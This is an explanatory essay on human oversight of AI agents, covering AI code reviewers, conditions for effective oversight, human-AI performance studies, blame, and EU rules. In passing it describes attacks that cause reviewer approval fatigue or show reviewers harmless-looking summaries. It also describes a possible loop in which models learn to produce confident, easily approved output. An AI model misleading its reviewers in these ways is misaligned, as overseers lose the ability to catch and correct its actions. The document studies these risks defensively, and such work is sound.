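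Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. This is a sensible way to reduce review, because the experts first established how good the work was. Their evaluation is also more careful than most companies' everyday checks, since Epoch's graders were looking for faults and had written criteria, while a busy manager may have neither the criteria nor the time.

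### AI reviewers and false alarms

A second AI model can read the output before the person does and point out likely errors. OpenAI has built such a reviewer for code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose to catch somewhat fewer errors in exchange for fewer false alarms. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with auto mode, for much the same reason.

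They express the value of reporting a possible bug as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

C(saved) is the loss that a correct warning prevents, C(verification) is the effort of checking the warning, and C(false alarm) is the extra harm from a wrong one. Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of a developer's time, checking a warning takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10. A warning with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. One with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out, even though leaving out such warnings will miss some real bugs.

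The right balance depends on the stakes. If the same bug could make a hospital lose a week of work, even the warning with a 10% chance would be well worth reading. OpenAI lets developers adjust the reviewer's instructions for this reason. When it trains models to write code, however, it chooses oversensitive checks, because a false alarm there doesn't waste a developer's time.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed changes. In use, it commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. A change suggests the author found the comment useful, though some authors may have complied without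 checking whether it was right.

These figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested it on problems that people or earlier reviewers had already found. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful findings in code written by Codex and in code written by people, and so far considers it about equally effective on both. The company still warns that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

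Other tools produce more false alarms. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) analysed developers' responses to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.2% of the functional defects it reported, while 35.8% were false positives. Functional defects made up 43.3% of its comments, whereas human reviewers rarely raise them and tend to comment on structure and documentation. The tool can therefore complement a human reviewer, but somebody has to separate the real defects from the false positives.

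AI reviewers are less reliable when checking the work requires skills they lack. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges to grade freelance projects such as architectural designs and animations. The judges ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They couldn't reliably operate the professional software needed to inspect the files, so they were likely to accept an attractive picture of a flawed building. Epoch also found, in its November round, that models preferred their own output to better human work.

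Sometimes an AI reviewer checks something that a person would skip. The scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* assessed AI reviews of research papers, and several were impressed that the models had read the raw code. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another said that reading code regularly would take too much time. Some of the scientists asked Claude Code whether the AI reviewers' claims were correct.

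## When a person's involvement amounts to oversight

A company that advertises a human in the loop is usually relying on an argument it doesn't state. Written out, it goes like this:

1. A person is present.
2. They can see what matters.
3. They can judge it.
4. They have the time, power and motive to act.
5. The system is therefore safer than it would be without them.
6. Someone is accountable if it still goes wrong.

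A bank clerk who phones a customer before releasing a large transfer may satisfy all six claims, while someone who clicks "Allow" on a command they can't read may satisfy only the first.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to test the claims about the person. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions:

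- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the person only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. A person may lack it because they are exhausted, or because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
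- Fitting intentions are present if the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

These conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each a person needs depends on the context. Someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need the ability to disregard its recommendation, while someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough. People can therefore use their conditions to identify what an arrangement lacks, but somebody still has to measure the catch rate to find out whether it works.

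The first three conditions also make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility. By that definition, an overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for failing to prevent harm, even if they clicked "Approve". Taken literally, the definition would also excuse a lawyer who never looked up his citations, because he didn't know they were false. The definition works better if epistemic access includes what a person could easily have found out.

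### From being present to being able to act

The person involved in an agent's decision may not be the right one. Zhu and Cai argue that the people an agent affects need their own ways to learn about a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. Having an employee approve a cancellation doesn't give the customer any of these.

Conversely, someone can exercise oversight while absent. Sterz and colleagues count stepping in while a system runs as oversight, but also adjusting its settings and reversing its faulty decisions. An owner who denies an agent access to the payroll account prevents one kind of harm without having to watch the agent work.

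A one-line summary may be wrong, but a full display can overwhelm the reviewer, because an agent can produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them. Attackers may also target the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites Google DeepMind work in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

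The best reply is that people need only enough information for the decision in front of them. In one method Sterz and colleagues describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. An AI travel agent that worked this way would ask its user to choose only when more than one hotel seemed to fit the request.

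A person who sees the relevant facts can still judge them badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

But people aren't always poor judges. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. An agent's user also knows things no expert does, such as which weekend they meant.

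Even someone who recognizes an error may have little reason to stop the agent. The user wants the task finished, and a manager may judge employees by how much work they approve. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. Making people answer for their decisions can help but can also backfire. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad result through because they doubt they could justify the override.

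Employers can remove some of these conflicts by assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to prevent bad oversight by people with conflicting interests, but a motivating and satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. People using agents at home usually have a strong motive to protect their own money, but perhaps a weaker one to protect other people's.

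The table rates each of the five jobs against the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues did not rate the jobs, so the ratings are inferences from the evidence on each one.

| Job | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the task | Strong over goals and access; weak over later steps | Knows what they want, but not what will happen later | Good; they can take their time | Wants a good result; may overlook risks to others |
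| Takeover | Full control of one step; can refuse it | Sees the current page, but often not how the agent got there | Usually good | Wants to get past the obstacle |
| Approval | Can block an action before it takes effect | Depends on how the request describes the action | Declines as requests accumulate | Wants the right action, but also wants the agent to continue |
| Watching | Can stop what hasn't happened yet, if quick enough | Sees many steps; may not recognize the wrong one | Poor over long, uneventful runs | Often competes with other work |
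| Final-work review | Can reject the output; often can't undo the actions | Sees the output, but may not see omissions or side effects | Good without a deadline; poor under a quota | Strong if their reputation depends on it; weaker if speed matters more |

No job reliably meets all four conditions, but a company can combine jobs to cover the gaps. If an agent pays invoices, a finance manager could restrict it to paying known suppliers, and a clerk could approve any payment above $5,000 after seeing the bank details on the original invoice. An employee with no stake in fast payment could review the full record each week. The manager can't foresee every invoice and the clerk sees only one payment at a time, but the reviewer might notice that a supplier has billed twice, perhaps in time to recover the money.

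### Whether adding a person improves the result

Even a capable overseer can make a system worse by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine tests with different scales, it uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

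People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Results varied widely around the average. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people left the combination 0.54 below the AI alone. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks where they created something, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

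One experiment used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

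That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The two analyses' confidence intervals overlap, so they don't show that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis could test a combination against the AI alone, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. But the analyses share almost no studies and show the same pattern, so the limitations of older AI probably don't explain it.

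A company that has already decided to use an agent needs to know whether adding a person would improve on the agent alone. For a yes-or-no judgment, suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct answers. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *f*.

As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to remove more errors than they add. Suppose the AI gets 10 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors will fix six, but if they also reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they will add about ten new errors, leaving about 14 instead of the original 10.

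Such a reviewer can still be worth having, because one kind of error may cost more than the other. If each wrong action costs $500 and each needless refusal causes a delay costing $5, the reviewer prevents $3,000 in losses and adds $50 in delays. Even if checking each action takes $1 of the reviewer's time, the company comes out $1,950 ahead. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, so a company can't use them to determine whether a person is worth adding to prevent rare but expensive mistakes.

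The 2024 and 2026 analyses suggest that companies should think about which decisions to leave to people. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference. For instance, an agent could compare 200 flights and leave the traveller to decide whether avoiding a long stopover with a toddler is worth an extra $40.

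### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to people who use AI agents, and summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents get out of practice at critical thinking as well as at the work itself.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat user approval as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approvals can become training data. The next model may then learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that people approve quickly, which would make careful review even rarer.

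The evidence that people's abilities decline lastingly is weaker than the evidence that people tire within a session. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from students, essay writers and developers describing their own experience. Reduced brain connectivity while someone writes an essay with AI doesn't show that they would miss a dangerous command a year later. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

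Their remedies include changes to the software and to how employers organize the work. The evidence for them varies:

- Deliberate friction makes people think before they accept a result. For example, a reviewer might record their own answer before seeing the agent's. Experiments with other decision aids suggest that this can reduce over-reliance, but people tend to like such systems less.
- Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", reveal whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Anthropic's planted-command experiment shows that the method can measure attention, but not that regular planted errors would improve it.
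- In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The study in which Zhou and colleagues placed checkpoints within long tasks offers some indirect support, since people finished faster than with one check at the end.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation among people who oversee agents.

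They also recommend training, breaks and rewards for careful review. Sterz and colleagues say training can help if it exposes people to a system's mistakes, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how quickly reviewers decide, or how often they disagree, is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. A reviewer who knows that the company tracks disagreement could reject a few harmless actions each day to look attentive.

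The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate its results, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions during a long and changing task. It also argues that people probably can't adapt as fast as the systems change. This answer is reasonable for new users, but experienced users of Claude Code changed how they supervised it, so some people do adapt.

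Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and records of the agent's actions are necessary but not sufficient. They note that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

They also reject the idea that alignment (training AI systems to act as people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that one common training method relies on people's ratings. If tired people prefer confident answers, more training on their preferences could reward the behaviour that makes oversight harder.

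### Who takes the blame

A person can be held responsible for a system's failures without having had much control over them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators were relying on misleading readings. Managers had also decided against shutting down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

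Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognize her correctly, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

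Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

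The lawyers who cited invented court cases were fairly held responsible, because they had access to the facts and the power to correct the brief. A user who approves a command when the prompt doesn't explain its effects is more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who lacked information they needed to make the right decision.

Green argues that laws can create the same problem. He reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated systems, others require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do what any of these approaches requires. The policies then make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the systems to the staff who operate them.

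In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

Green's proposal leaves people in these decisions but would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it was approved. He thinks some uses should be banned however well people oversee them, because the harm comes from what the system is for.

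A company doesn't need public approval to buy a coding agent, but it could adopt the part about evidence. Before relying on employees to approve an agent's actions, it could plant errors and count how many the employees catch. If they catch few, the managers who chose the arrangement know it is unreliable and can't reasonably blame the next employee who misses an error.

### What the rules require

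Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the person assigned to oversight must, as far as is appropriate, be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
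- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues find that this list covers causal power and epistemic access well but barely addresses intentions. Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias seems weak, given how many errors physicians trained in AI still made when given faulty advice.

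These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on what the agent is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that books hotels or edits ordinary code would not. A business that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank applicants may take on the developer's duties.

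Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organization must then let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

An organization can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "OK". European data protection authorities say, in guidance quoted by Green, that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision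 if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Some guidance also warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Frequent agreement is a useful warning sign, but it could also mean that the system is usually right. Green objects that requiring people to disagree more often won't help if they disagree in the wrong cases. He cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

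Article 22 could apply to a bank's agent that rejects loan applications. It has little bearing on a personal shopping agent, because that agent spends its own user's money and doesn't make significant decisions about anyone else.

The Singapore Consensus addresses agents more directly, but it is not law. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in a long task. Under their principle of human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review can supplement these decisions.

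Under this principle, developers build agents that can pause and ask for input, and the organization using the agent decides which forms of oversight suit its work. If the agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. Developers can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". By that standard, a company that turns on automatic approval for new users should be able to show that the agent has proved reliable.

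### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

None of these rules determines who loses the money when a user approves the wrong purchase. Suppose an agent selects a $500 non-refundable hotel room for the wrong weekend, and the user authorizes the payment with a fingerprint without noticing the date.

In most cases the user will bear the loss. Payment laws in the United States and the EU mainly protect customers against payments they did not authorize, and this user authorized the payment. The hotel has also provided what the booking specified. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so they could return the wrong coffee maker, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

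The user has a better case if the approval screen showed the right weekend and the agent booked another. If the hotel's page was accurate, the user would naturally bring a claim against the company that provides the agent. That company's terms of service may limit what it owes, and the law on such claims is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures as "still nascent".

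If an agent pays without asking, the user can argue that they never authorized the purchase, and the bank may answer that the user gave the agent access to the card. A signed Intent Mandate could help either side, depending on how vague the user's instruction was.

Businesses cannot easily blame their software when it misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A similar ruling about an agent would determine what the company owes the customer, but the company could still discipline the employee who approved the agent's action.

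New EU product liability rules apply to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data, so they might help someone whose agent deletes their family photographs. They don't cover purely financial losses, such as a wasted hotel booking.

It would be fairer to divide these losses by what each party could control. Only the user knows which weekend they wanted, so it is reasonable to expect them to check a date that the approval screen displays clearly. If the screen showed the wrong date, the provider should pay, even though the user approved the purchase with a fingerprint, because only the provider can ensure that the screen matches the booking.
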